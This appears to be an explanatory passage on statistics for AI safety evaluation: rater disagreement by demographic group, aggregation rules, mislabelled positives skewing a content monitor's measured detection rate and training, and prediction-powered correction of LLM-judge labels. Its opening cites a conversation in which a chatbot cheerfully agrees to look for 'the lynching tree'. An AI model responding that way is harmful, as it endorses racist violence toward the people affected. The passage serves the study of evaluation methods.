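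In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the raters who gave a definite answer, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. A majority vote of three raters drawn at random from them would be "safe" about 30% of the time. The result also depends on who the raters are, since 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the reply unsafe. A majority vote of three Black raters would be "unsafe" about 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for three White raters.

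The rule for combining answers also matters. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, a rating counted as unsafe if the rater chose "unsafe" on any of up to 25 questions. With 25 questions, a rater who wrongly did so 2% of the time on each, independently, would label about 40% of safe conversations unsafe. The researchers also removed 31 unreliable raters, partly for disagreeing with others unusually often. They first checked the response patterns by hand, which is important because an unusual rater may hold a real minority view.

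With ten positives, a single wrong label can change the result substantially. The detection rate rises from 80% to 89% if one of the two gambling requests the monitor missed was actually harmless, and falls to 78% if one of the eight it caught was harmless. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. A larger sample reduces the noise from such errors but not the bias. If a tenth of supposed positives are harmless and the monitor flags 5% of those, a true detection rate of 80% will look like 72.5% however many examples there are.

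Wrong labels can do more damage in training. Each example changes the gambling weights in proportion to the error in its score, so one harmless text labelled as gambling that scores 0.02 can change them more than nine true positives that each score 0.90 do together. In a large category, wrongly labelled texts differ from one another, so the effects of their peculiarities partly cancel out.

A small τ limits the damage from wrong labels by keeping the category's weights near the shared ones. Protection for unusual categories can increase the damage, because wrong labels make a category look unusual and the method then relies more on its data. Even Duan and Wang's method, which protects the other categories from bad labels, can't repair the category that has them. The comparison of methods should therefore include a version in which the operator deliberately mislabels one of the ten training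 positives.

A language model judge can provide many more labels, but its errors may be systematic. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, significance tests on a judge's raw scores produce too many false findings. For many numerical measures of agreement with people, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The remedy is prediction-powered inference, which averages the judge's labels over all texts and then adds the average difference between human and judge labels (human minus judge) on a subset that people have checked. If the judge calls 20% of the texts harmful but overstates the share by 6 percentage points on the checked subset, the corrected figure is 14%.

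A detection rate needs this correction twice, for the share of texts that are harmful and for the share that are both harmful and caught. The software requires at least 15 human labels, and a random subset of ordinary traffic might contain no gambling. For a category with ten positives, it is more practical to have several people with different backgrounds read all ten, publish how they voted, and recalculate the detection rate without each disputed request.
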